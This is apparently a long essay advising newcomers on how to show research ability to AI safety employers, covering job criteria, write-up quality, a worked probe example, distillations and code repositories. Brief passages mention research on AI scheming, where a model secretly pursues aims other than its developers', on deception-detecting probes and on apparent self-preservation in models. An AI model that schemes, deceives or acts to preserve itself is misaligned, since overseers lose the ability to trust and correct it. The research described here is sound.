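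AI companies can be difficult to enter for a related reason. MATS Research distinguishes research roles at these companies from jobs putting safety methods into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't easily study this product work, and the companies tend to fill such jobs with their own engineers. An outside candidate with specific expertise, for example in evaluating language models, has a better chance in safety research.

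The people MATS Research interviewed said that coding agents have not removed the need for engineering skill. They found that senior engineers got more from the tools because they noticed and corrected poor design in generated code, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Apollo Research similarly writes in *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, a listing still on a job board in August 2026, that strong software skills go with effective research even now. Google DeepMind's team cares more about how productive a candidate is with agents than without them.

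Anthropic advises people with engineering backgrounds to apply for engineering roles even if they want to do research. It says they will perform better in those interviews and have as much influence on the company's direction. Engineers there do a lot of research and are often first authors on papers. A self-taught programmer with a good alignment project may therefore not need to present themselves as a scientist.

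### Empirical research

Public projects most closely resemble the job in empirical alignment research, which tests AI models through experiments. In its job posting *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, which had an October 2025 deadline, Apollo Research accepts experience from academia, industry or independent research, and welcomes self-taught candidates. Applicants need to have designed and run experiments and to be able to find alternative explanations for their results. Apollo also asks for a record of excellent scientific writing, which is hard to show without written work that others can read.

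Both Apollo Research advertisements, however, make links to work samples optional, and all candidates who get far enough go through the same kind of assessment. It includes a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews on tasks close to the job. Apollo suggests that candidates prepare by building evaluations of language models in Inspect, an open-source tool that its staff use. This gives them a project to post and practice for the interviews, which is useful even if nobody at Apollo looks at the project.

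Apollo Research's newer advertisement is for research on scheming, in which an AI model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Apollo does not expect one person to meet all the criteria. It might hire someone for running experiments quickly, for experience of training models through trial and reward, or for the ability to turn vague concepts about scheming into experiments. A careful essay or research proposal could demonstrate the last of these without new data, which is unusual among stated criteria.

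METR considers public work in some of its hiring. Its late-2025 advertisement *Research Stream Lead* is aimed mainly at people who have led teams working on advanced AI, but METR also considers people with public research, writing, code "or some other artifact" that shows careful thought and an ability to advance its research. Another route is to have been a key contributor to several influential papers or posts with good methods and clear writing "without overstating results". A widely used open-source project can count as an outstanding achievement, as can founding a successful start-up.

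A public portfolio can get someone considered for that job, but METR says in the same advertisement that it evaluates candidates mainly through paid work tests. It usually adds an in-person trial, which lasts about two days according to its careers page as of December 2026. A trial gives METR a little of the direct experience that the MATS interviewees wanted, even if the candidate knows no one there.

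METR's advertised criteria for ordinary researchers have also shifted from past projects toward ability. A 2024 advertisement required at least one machine-learning research project in which the applicant had a major role. *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from March 2026, instead describes someone who knows the literature, notices subtle weaknesses in methods and can write great papers. The two jobs weren't identical, so this may not be a change of policy. A candidate could show in a work test that they fit the second description without having posted any work publicly.

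The AI Security Institute lists similar abilities for its research scientists, including finding flaws in other people's safety claims. It also wants good research taste and concise, well-motivated research proposals. A portfolio of only successful experiments would leave some of these abilities unproven. A critique of an existing paper that also proposes a better test would demonstrate more of them.

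What employers want may shift as AI does more of the routine research. MATS Research calls people who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda "Iterators", and people who create new research directions "Connectors". Employers mostly wanted Iterators in late 2025, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, choosing a good question would matter more for a newcomer than running many experiments. The shift is only a forecast, and when a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 account of hiring needs had held up, Teichman said he had not formally checked.

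### Theory

Theoretical alignment groups, which work more with mathematics than experiments, ask for less public work than one might expect. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly recruits visiting researchers for about ten weeks at a time. Most successful candidates have a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, and experience with machine learning is a bonus. Most of ARC's team started as visitors. It can hire someone directly for a permanent post, but the requirements are significantly higher.

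In an earlier recruitment post, ARC was open to people with no research record and advised them to look at its recent research problems to find out whether they could contribute. A self-taught mathematician could post an attempt at one of these problems, and a partial solution with a correct proof would be good evidence of ability. But they could just as well solve it privately and apply. ARC will learn more from ten weeks of shared work than from a public or private attempt. Such work is again close to the direct collaboration that the MATS interviewees preferred.

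Timaeus was hiring research scientists and engineers in April 2026. The group applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn from data. It expected all candidates to know something about its research agenda but did not require deep knowledge of the theory. A distillation might be good evidence here, because someone who can explain Timaeus's work accurately has shown that familiarity. A research scientist would presumably need other evidence as well.

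### Governance

AI governance is the study and design of the rules and institutions that control how people develop and use AI. People who do this work normally publish writing, and employers care whether the author understands how governments make decisions. GovAI's *Research Fellow* advertisement, which had a July 2025 deadline, has no strict educational requirement but does require established expertise in a relevant area and a demonstrated ability to produce excellent research. The most promising candidates typically have several years of research or policy experience.

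GovAI uses the same application form for one-year Research Scholar posts, meant for people with less experience. Applicants for either post can be early in their governance careers if they have enough background in another field. A paid work test follows the written application, and candidates may also have to plan their first two years of research. GovAI checks references in the final stage. Policy essays could help an applicant reach the work test, but someone with no background in any relevant subject would struggle to meet the essential criteria through essays alone.

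MATS Research's governance interviewees saw direct government experience, combined with knowledge of policy, as the main gap among applicants. Technically strong people often didn't know which agencies exist or how a legislature differs from an executive department. They could learn some of this by reading, but the timing of political decisions and building relationships across parties are harder to learn that way. MATS Research concluded that taking part in a real policy process was far more valuable than completing a policy project in isolation. It interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical research, so it has less evidence for this conclusion than for its others.

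80,000 Hours is more encouraging about experience, reporting that one to three years of policy work is plenty. It counts contributions to public consultations toward this. People outside government can submit them, and governments often publish them. For a self-taught candidate, a good contribution would be closer to the actual work than a general essay about AI risk.

### Stated criteria and actual choices

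Employers' formal demands for public work vary more than the general advice to publish suggests.

| Place of public work in the stated criteria | Employers and roles |
|---|---|
| Required in some form | AI Security Institute, scientists and engineers on one team |
| One of several ways to qualify | METR, research stream lead |
| Welcome but optional | Anthropic, all technical applicants; Apollo Research, research on scheming |
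| Not mentioned | Google DeepMind, safety team; Redwood Research, all roles; METR, general technical staff |

This table does not rank employers by how much they value a portfolio. An employer that doesn't mention blog posts may still read them, and one that requires visible work may give more weight to a technical assessment. Advertisements also have to attract applicants. METR says it would rather look at too many applications than miss a promising person, and the AI Security Institute tells people who are unsure whether they meet its criteria to apply anyway. This encouragement appears sincere, but it is easy for an employer to give and does not mean that less conventional applicants often succeed.

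Applicants to the British civil service have more reason to take the criteria literally. In another 2026 advertisement, for research scientists, AISI explains that Civil Service Commission rules require it to list all the selection criteria it uses for interviews. One is evidence of research excellence, which can come from peer-reviewed publications, technical reports or "equivalent outputs". The list gives no weights, so applicants can't tell how an interviewer will compare a forum post with a conference paper.

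The advertisements and the MATS interviews differ most on personal endorsements. A recommendation from someone the employer already trusts was the strongest signal in the interviews, but none of the advertisements described here lists one as a requirement, and it would look unfair if one did. Both accounts could be accurate if they concern different decisions. Public work might persuade an employer to consider a stranger, while an endorsement might settle the choice among the last few candidates. The interviews do not separate the stages of hiring clearly enough to confirm this.

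Hobbhahn found hiring in the field fairly meritocratic and thought that a social network helped only a bit. He argues that connections can't make up for poor skills, which is compatible with the MATS interviewees' view that a colleague can judge skills more accurately than a stranger. An employer might hire the best person it can identify and still overlook people whom nobody it trusts has seen at work.

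Hobbhahn's recommendation of public evidence, like much career advice, also suffers from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from people who got through a selection process without counting those who did not. Several people or organisations invited him to apply for jobs or help with projects, and they almost always mentioned one of his public blog posts. People who posted for a year and heard from nobody are unlikely to run a hiring round later and write about what they learned.

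The error can be large. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 800 have a public portfolio and 200 do not. Employers hire 40 people with portfolios and 10 without. In a survey of those 50 hires, 80% would have a portfolio, and many might sincerely credit it for their job. But both groups had a 5% success rate, so having a portfolio made no visible difference. If employers had instead hired 48 people with portfolios and 2 without, the rates would be 6% and 1%, and the advice to build one would have much better support. We can't tell these cases apart from successful applicants' advice unless someone also counts the unsuccessful ones.

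Even that wouldn't show that posting caused the difference. More able and motivated people may be more likely to post, and they might have done better than others even without posting. Hobbhahn's public writing brought him invitations, but he had also been doing a doctorate in machine learning, and he reached several final rounds when applying for jobs in 2022 without getting an offer. He thought the employers had chosen correctly each time.

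People who hire can be wrong for a different reason. They see both successful and unsuccessful applicants, so they know more about the whole pool than a successful candidate does. But they usually learn how someone performs only if they hire them. An employer that rejects nearly everyone without a portfolio will have few chances to find out that some of them were excellent, so it will stay confident in portfolios whether or not that confidence is justified.

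An employer could test its criteria by hiding the links to public work in a random half of applications and having staff screen both halves as usual. Everyone who passed the screening would then take the same work test, marked without names. If the applicants whose links were visible did better, the links would have helped the screeners choose. None of the employers described here appears to have published such a comparison, so the case for public work depends largely on what they say about themselves.

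## What makes a research write-up good evidence of ability?

Employers rarely publish the standard they use to judge a write-up. The closest thing to one is the set of instructions that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives applicants to his MATS stream. Applicants do a short research project and write it up, and the instructions describe what he rewards in more detail than the job advertisements do.

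### Nanda's application task

In the round of Neel Nanda's MATS applications that closed in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They sent Nanda a write-up and an executive summary, which could take up to two more hours. They could study the field beforehand for as long as they liked. The next round had a December deadline, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025). About 32 applicants would join a five-week online programme, and about eight of them would continue to 12 weeks of in-person research.

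Nanda most wants to learn something new from an application. The usual way to do this is to form a hypothesis about a model, gather evidence for and against it, and explain both clearly. An older description of his stream, on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, lists the skills he looks for and how applicants can show them. They can show scepticism by discussing other hypotheses and the limits of their evidence, practicality by running plenty of interesting experiments, and creativity by thinking of a good experiment that hadn't occurred to him. He gives enthusiasm little weight because it is easy to fake. He much prefers "a small yet rigorous claim" to a fascinating one stated with far too much confidence.

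Nanda encourages applicants to use language models for code, prose or anything else, because he wants to know how well they do research with the tools they would normally use. They remain responsible for the quality, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output. MATS's general rule is stricter and bars applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular form or test allows it. Nanda's rule is closer to the conditions under which people post their own work, since nobody supervises how they write it. Polished prose now does little to raise a reader's opinion of an author, but careless prose can still lower it a lot, because a reader who finds an empty paragraph will wonder whether the author checked the numbers.

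Applicants may also submit existing interpretability work, but Nanda holds it to a higher standard. The time limit tells him roughly how much effort went into a new project, whereas an older one might have taken six months and had an experienced supervisor. Every project in a public portfolio raises the same uncertainty, which candidates can reduce by saying how long the work took and who or what helped them.

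There is little evidence that the task identifies the right people. In one 2025 cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had minimal experience of interpretability, and he reports that they did very well. But nobody knows how the applicants he rejected would have done, and he himself calls the selection very noisy. He also chooses his final eight largely on a two-week research sprint, which participants do in pairs at the end of the online programme, rather than on the write-ups.

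Applicants who do the task also end up with a project they can post. *Linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning* is a 20-hour application project, posted on LessWrong almost unedited. It investigates whether a model that reasons in numbers instead of words has several lines of thought present at once, and whether they can be steered. The author says at the top that the results seem strange and asks readers for ideas. That candour is a good start, but an employer would then look for what the author had done to find out why.

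### What each part of a write-up shows

The choice of question is evidence of research taste, but it is also the part of a project that a beginner can most reasonably borrow. Nanda thinks that having good ideas is the slowest research skill to learn, because it can take months to find out whether an idea was good, and he advises newcomers to start by extending an existing paper. Lee Sharkey, who mentored another MATS stream while at Apollo Research, predicted on the same MATS page that devising their own project would neither help nor hurt applicants on average. He was most excited by people who could generate good research directions, but expected most applicants to be worse than he was at finding directions that interested him.

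Taking a question from earlier work does little harm to a candidate's case if they can explain why it is still worth asking. Interpretability has fads, and people who learn the field from older papers often take up problems that specialists have dropped. Two sentences on what earlier researchers found and left open are enough to show that the candidate knows the current state of the field.

Nanda recommends building a write-up around one to three claims, because readers won't remember more than a few sentences. Someone who has run 15 experiments has to decide which matter, and that decision is evidence of judgement. Each claim should be precise enough to be wrong. An experiment could disprove "This probe detects deception better than asking the model does", whereas almost no result would contradict "Interpretability can help detect deception". The summary should state the claims and the main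 evidence, since many readers stop there.

The evidence for each claim shows whether the author can design an experiment. Readers need to know which model the author used, how much data, and how many times the experiment ran. Four striking examples may be the best of 400, so Nanda wants authors to include some randomly selected ones. He also wants them to separate predictions made before seeing the results from explanations they thought of afterwards. Readers have to take the author's word for this unless the author kept a dated record of the predictions.

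Good baselines are evidence that the author knows the field, because choosing them requires knowing what a specialist would try first. A baseline is a simpler method that a new one has to beat. Suppose an author changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity (steering). The obvious baseline is to rewrite the model's instructions, and if that works equally well, few people will need the steering. The author also has to put similar effort into tuning both methods. A related check is to remove the parts of a complicated method one at a time. Nanda gives the example of a technique for making models unlearn information. Its developers thought it relied on a meaningful direction in the model's internal activity, but later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well.

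Testing alternative explanations shows scepticism about one's own work, which is probably the quality employers find hardest to judge from a CV. The tests don't need to be sophisticated. A newcomer who rules out a dull explanation in an afternoon has shown more scepticism than one who spends a month on an elaborate method without considering it. In one project that Nanda supervised, researchers studying apparent self-preservation in advanced AI models needed only to vary the prompts and watch what the models did.

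A limitations section is useful if it is specific. Almost any author can write that future work should use larger models and more data. A specific limitation, such as "All our false statements came from one website, so the probe may have learned that site's style," shows what could overturn the result and that the author has looked at the data.

The next steps an author proposes are also evidence of taste, and here the author can't rely on the paper they started from. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how an applicant with no machine-learning experience on their CV won a place in an OpenAI safety stream in 2026. The applicant thinks a written research proposal was the main reason they got an interview. They advise against proposing a follow-up that the original paper already suggests, since it shows no original thought. Their own proposal specified the models they would use,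 the evaluations they would run, and how various intermediate results would change their plans. This is one person's impression, and eight other streams rejected them. But a plan that covers different possible results shows that the author has considered how the experiment might go wrong, which a list of topics doesn't show.

A language model can now draft all of these parts, including a sensible list of limits, so generic versions are weak evidence of ability. A careful reader can still check whether the parts fit together, with the baseline reflecting how the author built the dataset, the limits explaining an oddity in the results, and the next experiment addressing the most serious limit. An AI system may manage that too, in which case the write-up shows at least that the author recognised good work and chose to post it. An interviewer then has to find out what else the author can do.

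### One project written up twice

A hypothetical project illustrates the difference. An author trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. The model reads a statement, such as "Lyon is in Spain", and the probe classifies it as true or false. The probe is right on 92% of 1,000 test statements about cities and chemical elements.

In the weak version, the author announces a lie detector for language models, gives the 92% figure, and shows four statements the probe classified correctly. The author also suggests that AI companies could use the method to catch deceptive models.

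In the strong version, the author starts by counting the test statements and finds that 850 of the 1,000 are false. A program that always answers "false" would score 85% without looking at the model at all, so the probe is only 7 points better than that. The author then separates the two kinds of statement. The probe is right about 835 of the 850 false ones (98%) but only 85 of the 150 true ones (57%). Averaging the two rates gives the balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds equally:

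balanced accuracy = (835/850 + 85/150) / 2 = 77%

Readers of the weak version couldn't have worked this out. With 80 errors in total, the balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 73%, if all the errors were on true statements, to 95%, if all were on false ones.

Next, the author tests whether the probe works on topics it wasn't trained on. They collect 400 statements, half true and half false, on eight new topics. The probe gets 244 right, or 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

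| Test | Probe | Always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Original topics, 850 false and 150 true | 92% | 85% |
| Original topics, both kinds counted equally | 77% | 50% |
| New topics, 200 false and 200 true | 61% | 50% |

With 400 statements, the margin of error on the last figure is about 5 points either way, so the probe probably beats guessing. With only 50 statements, the margin would have been about 14 points, and the author couldn't have ruled out luck. A strong write-up would also mention that, even with 400 statements, the true uncertainty is larger than the usual formula gives, because statements on the same topic resemble each other and there are only eight topics.

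The author now claims only that, on this one model, the probe picks up something related to truth on the topics it was trained on, and that little of it carries over to other topics. The author also drops the phrase "lie detector", which the experiment never supported. To lie, a model has to assert something it treats as false, and here it only read statements that other people had written. Even a probe with 99% accuracy on every topic would need a separate test on a model that was lying.

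Finally, the author proposes a follow-up experiment to check whether the probe is detecting unusual combinations of words, which might be more common in false statements. They would train another classifier on the words alone. If it also scored about 61% on the new topics, there would be no sign that the model's internal activity adds anything. If it scored 50%, the probe's small advantage would be more interesting.

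Both authors trained the same probe, which a coding agent could have done for them. The second also noticed that the test data were lopsided, designed a test that could have overturned the result, and reported what happened. This might have taken an extra day or two. The project resembles one Nanda suggests to beginners: repeat an earlier study of truth probes on a newer model and try to make the probes fail.

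A recruiter who reads only titles might still prefer the lie detector. An alignment researcher would probably soon ask about the share of false statements, and would then hold the overclaiming against the first author.

### When a negative result is better evidence

The strong version ends with a mostly negative result, which many newcomers would be reluctant to post. Nanda thinks well of people who publish careful negative results and poorly of people who exaggerate their results.

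The reason is partly statistical. Suppose a newcomer tries 20 ideas that are all wrong, and each test has a 5% chance of giving a positive result by luck. The chance of at least one positive result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

so a single success, posted without the 19 failures, is poor evidence that the author found anything. A coding agent can try 200 variants overnight, and the chance of a lucky success is then almost 100%. Authors can guard against this by setting some data aside and testing only their final method on it. But a reader who sees one positive result and no mention of other attempts can't tell whether the author did so.

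Surprising results deserve even more suspicion, because the hypotheses behind them are less likely to be true. Suppose an author tests 1,000 hypotheses, and the tests detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. If half the hypotheses are true, the tests will produce 400 real discoveries and 25 false alarms. If only 2% are true, they will produce 16 real discoveries and 49 false alarms. A candidate who reports a surprising result therefore needs much stronger evidence than one who reports a plausible result.

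However, a failed experiment is not evidence of ability by itself. An experiment can fail because the idea was wrong, the code had a bug, or there was too little data. A negative result becomes good evidence of ability when the author has addressed the last two possibilities. In the probe example, the 77% on the original topics helps do this because it shows that the code can find a signal when there is one.

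Liu and Sreedhar use the same kind of control in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, a 2026 paper on the ICML conference website. They built a set of 470 test items covering 11 cognitive biases, such as the neglect of base rates. They found a direction in one model's internal activity that let them control its biased answers, but the direction didn't transfer cleanly to a closely related model trained to reason at length. Because the method worked on the first model under the same procedure, its failure on the second is informative. The title also carefully limits the claim to one kind of steering at one strength, rather than saying that steering doesn't work on reasoning models.

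A portfolio of only negative results would leave an employer unsure about the candidate's ability. Research jobs also require finding things that work, and someone who always chooses hopeless questions may lack research taste, however well they analyse the results.

### Original results and replications

An original result can show the widest range of abilities, because the author has to choose the question as well as answer it. It is also the hardest to assess, because nobody knows the right answer in advance and the reader may have to search the literature to find out whether the result is new. Newcomers quite often repeat existing work without realising it, and Nanda has less sympathy for this now that language models can search the literature for them.

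A replication, which repeats someone else's experiment, is easier to judge because the reader can compare the result with the original. It shows technical skill and care but provides little evidence of taste. It also takes much less work than it used to. If the original code is public, a coding agent may be able to reproduce the main result with very little help, so a replication that only confirms a paper is now weak evidence of ability.

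When a candidate extends a published paper, the strength of the evidence depends largely on what they change. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Nanda points out that testing this on another model is easy, because the candidate can reuse the data. Testing whether some other behaviour works the same way is harder, because the candidate has to build a new dataset and decide what would count as success. An employer would learn a good deal more from the second project, even if the other behaviour turned out to work differently.

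A failed replication can be the most impressive, but it requires the most work. The original authors had more experience than the candidate, so readers will at first suspect that the candidate made a mistake. To persuade readers, the candidate has to reproduce part of the original result, find the step where the two studies diverge, and ideally show that changing this step alone makes the effect appear or disappear. Sending the findings to the original authors before posting also helps, because they may point out a mistake. If they can't, the candidate can say so in the write-up.

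### Distillations

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, made the best-known case for distillation. They argue that research fields accumulate a debt when researchers publish ideas without digesting them properly, because everyone who comes later has to do that work again. Suppose each of *N* researchers spends *a* hours explaining their own idea and *b* hours understanding each of the others. Each person's total is then

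*a* + *b*(*N* − 1)

As an illustration, if each person in a field of 101 spends 10 hours explaining their own work and 2 hours understanding each other person's, the total is 210 hours per person. If everyone spent 20 hours explaining, and this cut the time for understanding to 1 hour, the total would fall to 120 hours per person. Olah and Carter say that Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours.

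Olah and Carter's argument also implies that a good distillation is strong evidence of ability. They say that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they don't think researchers can hand the work to less skilled people. They also admit that the field doesn't treat distillation as a real research contribution, and that people who want to do it have no career path. Employers could therefore rank a candidate's excellent distillation below a mediocre experiment.

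In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called for more distillers, people who explain existing research clearly. He thought many technical researchers in the field were mediocre or worse at explaining their results, and that even reasonably good explainers had to work hard at it. One of his own posts came out about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics, because explaining it took so long. He thought the scarce skills were inventing new examples and finding the intuitive story behind the mathematics. He also saw distillation as a way to meet researchers, since someone who has explained a researcher's public work well can then offer to help with more. Others had started planning a course around the same time, and *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes the resulting six-week programme.

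A later reviewer of Wentworth's call thought some of the distillations that followed were great but many were mediocre, and had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. Writing a distillation is a natural way to learn a subject, so many of the writers were beginners, and their posts made the good ones harder to find. Wentworth had asked for skilled specialists, but contests and training programmes produced many first attempts. In terms of the signalling model, a passable distillation was too easy to produce to separate the able from the rest.

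An employer has little reason to be impressed by a clear summary of one paper, because with AI the candidate may have needed only a few minutes to produce it. People were already wondering when language models could summarize research back when GPT-3 was the obvious model to try, as a comment headed *At what point can large language models start to do distillation* shows. By September 2025 Nanda was advising people new to interpretability to give papers to a language model, ask it for a summary, and question it about whatever they didn't understand. A model can fit its explanation to the reader's background and answer follow-up questions, which a blog post can't do.

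Some distillations are still informative about the author's ability. The author might compare five papers that use the same word in different ways, work out an example that exposes a hidden assumption, or find a gap in a proof. This is close to original research, and finding a mistake arguably is original research. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential paper on how a trained model might come to pursue aims of its own, largely organised ideas that many alignment researchers already had. Few newcomers will write anything as useful, but they can also aim to give specialists a better way to think about something they already half understand.

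An employer can also quickly test whether the writer of a distillation understands the research. Someone who does should be able to explain it without notes, say where its argument is weakest, and apply the idea to a case that the post doesn't cover. A distillation is therefore a reasonable topic for an interview, although it is probably no longer enough to get a candidate an interview.

### Conceptual arguments

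Experiments can't yet settle some alignment questions. In a conceptual piece on such a question, an author might argue that a certain training method would teach future models to hide their aims. A good piece of this kind shows that the author can define vague terms, follow an argument through several steps and take objections seriously. It is weak evidence of whether they can write code or run an experiment.

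The mix of abilities needed depends on the kind of theory. One stream in MATS's summer 2026 programme works on agent foundations, which here means studying when people can justifiably trust AI systems. Its mentor says an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Someone with great philosophical depth and almost no mathematics might be acceptable but would struggle to produce or check proofs, while a strong mathematician with no philosophy might not be able to tell which theorems are worth proving. An essay without mathematics, or a proof without any discussion of why it matters, therefore gives this mentor evidence of only one of the two skills.

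Conceptual arguments are harder to check than experiments because there is no code to run and no result that could contradict the argument. Language models also write fluent essays about AI risk, so fluency is very little evidence of ability. Authors can make their arguments easier to test by stating the assumptions separately, working through one concrete case in detail, answering the best published objection, and saying what observation would change their mind. For example, an argument that training will produce deceptive models is more convincing if the author predicts which models should show early signs of deception and which shouldn't.

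A sound criticism of an existing argument may be a better first project than a new theory of alignment. The reader already knows the argument and can quickly judge whether the objection works. A grand theory from an unknown author takes much longer to evaluate, and many people will not spend that time on it.

### Turning a post into a preprint or workshop paper

Nanda thinks good public work is a newcomer's best credential, and that readers care more about its quality than about whether the author did it alone or in a prestigious doctoral programme. He says starting with blog posts is fine. He also thinks people overestimate the standard for preprints and workshop papers, and that turning a high-quality post into a preprint takes little extra effort.

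The main benefit of a preprint is that more people recognise the format. A university admissions committee or a recruiter who has never heard of LessWrong will be familiar with a paper that has an abstract, a method and references. The author also has to describe related work, and may find that somebody has already answered the question. A self-taught author may also need to find an endorser. However, the results are no more reliable than they were in the post, and an interpretability researcher who has read the post carefully learns almost nothing from the new format.

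A workshop paper adds the opinions of peer reviewers, whose comments may help the author improve it. Many workshops are non-archival, so the author can still submit the work to a main conference later. Acceptance at a conference is a stronger sign of quality but a noisy one. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first had picked out for special attention. He also says interpretability researchers care less about peer review than people in most academic fields.

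Established researchers use posts as well. Conmy and Nanda published a set of short findings from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". A newcomer can also post a small result instead of stretching it into a paper. The probe project would make a good post as it stands. To make it a workshop paper, the author should probably run the words-only comparison, repeat the test on two or three other models, and check how the result relates to earlier work on truth probes. If the probe fails on new topics in every model, the paper can make a modest but well-supported claim, and if it fails in only one, the author can ask why that model differs, which is a better question than the original.

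## What does a code repository show about its author?

A repository lets readers check the author's account of an experiment in a write-up. In the probe example, anyone who opened the test data could count the false statements. However, studies of software hiring suggest that few employers look this closely.

### How employers have read GitHub profiles

Hiring people based on their public code became a popular idea in the early 2010s. In 2011 Resig, who created the programming library jQuery, tweeted that he would "take a Github commit log over a resume any day". A commit is a saved change to the code, and the log lists the changes in order. Resig later clarified that nobody should require a GitHub profile, or even prefer candidates who have one. Capiluppi, Serebrenik and Singer thought online contributions could especially help people without a formal degree, because employers would have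 something else to judge them by.

In 2013, Marlow and Dabbish published an early interview study of how employers use code repositories to assess candidates. According to the summary in *Visual Resume* (Kuttal, Chen and colleagues, 2021), employers mostly checked what took little effort to check. They looked at a candidate's total activity, although they thought the type of contribution and the candidate's manner with other people were important. They didn't read the changed lines of code, and they assumed that a contribution to a project with a good reputation was good too.

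Checking a candidate's code contributions properly takes many steps. An employer has to find the projects the candidate worked on, pick out the candidate's commits from everyone else's, and open them one at a time. The discussion about a change is on a separate page.

Singer, Figueira Filho and colleagues (2013), in *Mutual Assessment in the Social Programmer Ecosystem*, interviewed 12 recruiters and 14 developers, a few of whom also helped with hiring. Recruiters first filtered candidates by their listed skills and only then looked at their activity online. The more technical ones checked whether candidates wrote tests, used version control properly and commented their code. One developer who hired people said he wouldn't want anyone who didn't write tests. Recruiters without a technical background struggled to interpret this activity, and some ignored it. Only five of the 12 recruiters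 had ever used sites such as GitHub to assess a candidate.

Employers may read more of a developer's work if a tool makes it easier. Kuttal and colleagues built one that summarises a developer's contributions and links to the details. Nine people from industry tried an early version, and all nine started with the summary and then opened individual contributions. One complained that activity counts were meaningless without some measure of quality. But the participants had set aside time to try the tool, so a recruiter with 300 applications might not read as much.

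These studies are about ordinary software jobs, and most of the interviews are over a decade old. An alignment researcher hiring for their own team is probably more like the technical recruiters, and may care more about the experiment than the code. Still, a candidate should assume that the first reader will look at the repository for only a minute or two. One interviewee in *Investigating the Online Recruitment and Selection Journey of Novice Software Engineers* (2024) warned against filling a GitHub profile with graphics and animations.

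### What a reader can check in a research repository

Alignment employers don't seem to publish a checklist for repositories. The checks below run from least to most effort, starting with what a hurried reader sees first.

The readme, an introductory text file that GitHub displays on a repository's front page, should state the result. Readers learn almost nothing from "Code for my truth-probe project", but they can learn what the author found and why it might matter from "A probe that scored 92% on familiar topics scored 61% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%". A good first paragraph is evidence that the author can pick out the main finding and explain it briefly.

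A reader who is still interested may try to run the code. Ideally, one command redraws the main figure. Often the figure turns out to depend on a file the author deleted or a step the author did by hand, so a working command is evidence of engineering skill and some thought for other people. If the full experiment needs expensive hardware, the author can save the intermediate results so that the figure takes a minute to redraw on a laptop, and say what a full run would cost. A successful run confirms only that the code produces the figure, so it would not reveal that the 92% in the weak version of the probe project is misleading.

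The reader can check whether the author recorded the exact version of each software library, the model and the dataset. This is called pinning, and it matters because an update can change a result or stop the code from running. The author should also record the random seeds, the numbers that determine the program's random choices, such as which statements go into the training data. Recording both is evidence that the author runs experiments carefully.

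Using several seeds is better evidence than recording one. Suppose the probe's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the average run, so an author who reports only the best seed overstates the probe's typical accuracy by that much. A repository that includes all ten results lets the reader see the spread.

Each claim in the write-up should also link to the script that produced the result. For the 61% figure, the link would lead to the script that scored the 400 statements on new topics, and to a file with the probe's answer to each one. Without these links, a reader who doubts a number has to search through perhaps 30 scripts, and most readers will give up. While adding the links, the author will also notice any claim that has no experiment behind it. The links come about as close as anything in a repository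 can to showing how carefully its author reasons from evidence to conclusions.

Tests are small programs that check other code. Research code often has few of them, and the most informative ones check the experiment itself. One test for the probe project could confirm that no statement appears in both the training and the test data. Another could train the probe on randomly shuffled labels and confirm that its accuracy on a balanced test set falls to about 50%. If it stayed at 70%, information about the answers would be leaking in somewhere. Tests like these suggest that the author thought about how the result could be wrong.

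The history of changes takes longest to read, but it can show how the author handled a mistake. Suppose the first version of the probe classified 950 of 1,000 test statements correctly, but 400 of those statements were also in the training data. If the probe got all 400 right, it got only 550 of the other 600 right, or about 92%. A commit that replaces the duplicates and lowers the reported accuracy from 95% to 92% is good evidence that the author checks their own work and corrects it even when the result looks worse.

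Authors control the history of their own repositories. They can upload everything in a single commit, rewrite earlier commits, or give them false dates. A tidy history is therefore weak evidence of how the work went. An author who wants to prove that they made a prediction before running the experiment would do better to post it on a forum that dates posts automatically.

### Changes accepted into other people's projects

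A candidate can also contribute code to someone else's project, usually through a pull request, which is a proposed change that other people can read and discuss. The project's maintainer decides whether to accept it and often asks for revisions first, and the candidate can't rewrite the maintainer's comments. Because the maintainer will have to maintain the code afterwards and usually has no reason to flatter a stranger, acceptance is a little like a very short reference.

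For *The Open Source Resume*, Saha, D'Andria and Menezes (2025) asked 20 US hiring managers at technology companies what they would need to see from a student to feel it was a mistake not to interview them. Each manager then described contributions that would demonstrate the qualities they wanted. The table gives examples for four of the seven qualities that came up. An "issue" is a bug or missing feature that someone has reported to a project.

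| Quality | Managers who wanted it | Evidence that one of them would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 17 of 20 | Ten solved issues of various types, at least one of them of medium or high difficulty |
| Initiative | 14 of 20 | One improvement nobody had asked for, and two cases of helping someone join the project |
| Teamwork | 13 of 20 | Two pull requests revised after critical feedback, and two comments that improved other people's |
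| Curiosity | 9 of 20 | Two newly discovered bugs, and one complex bug traced to its cause and explained |

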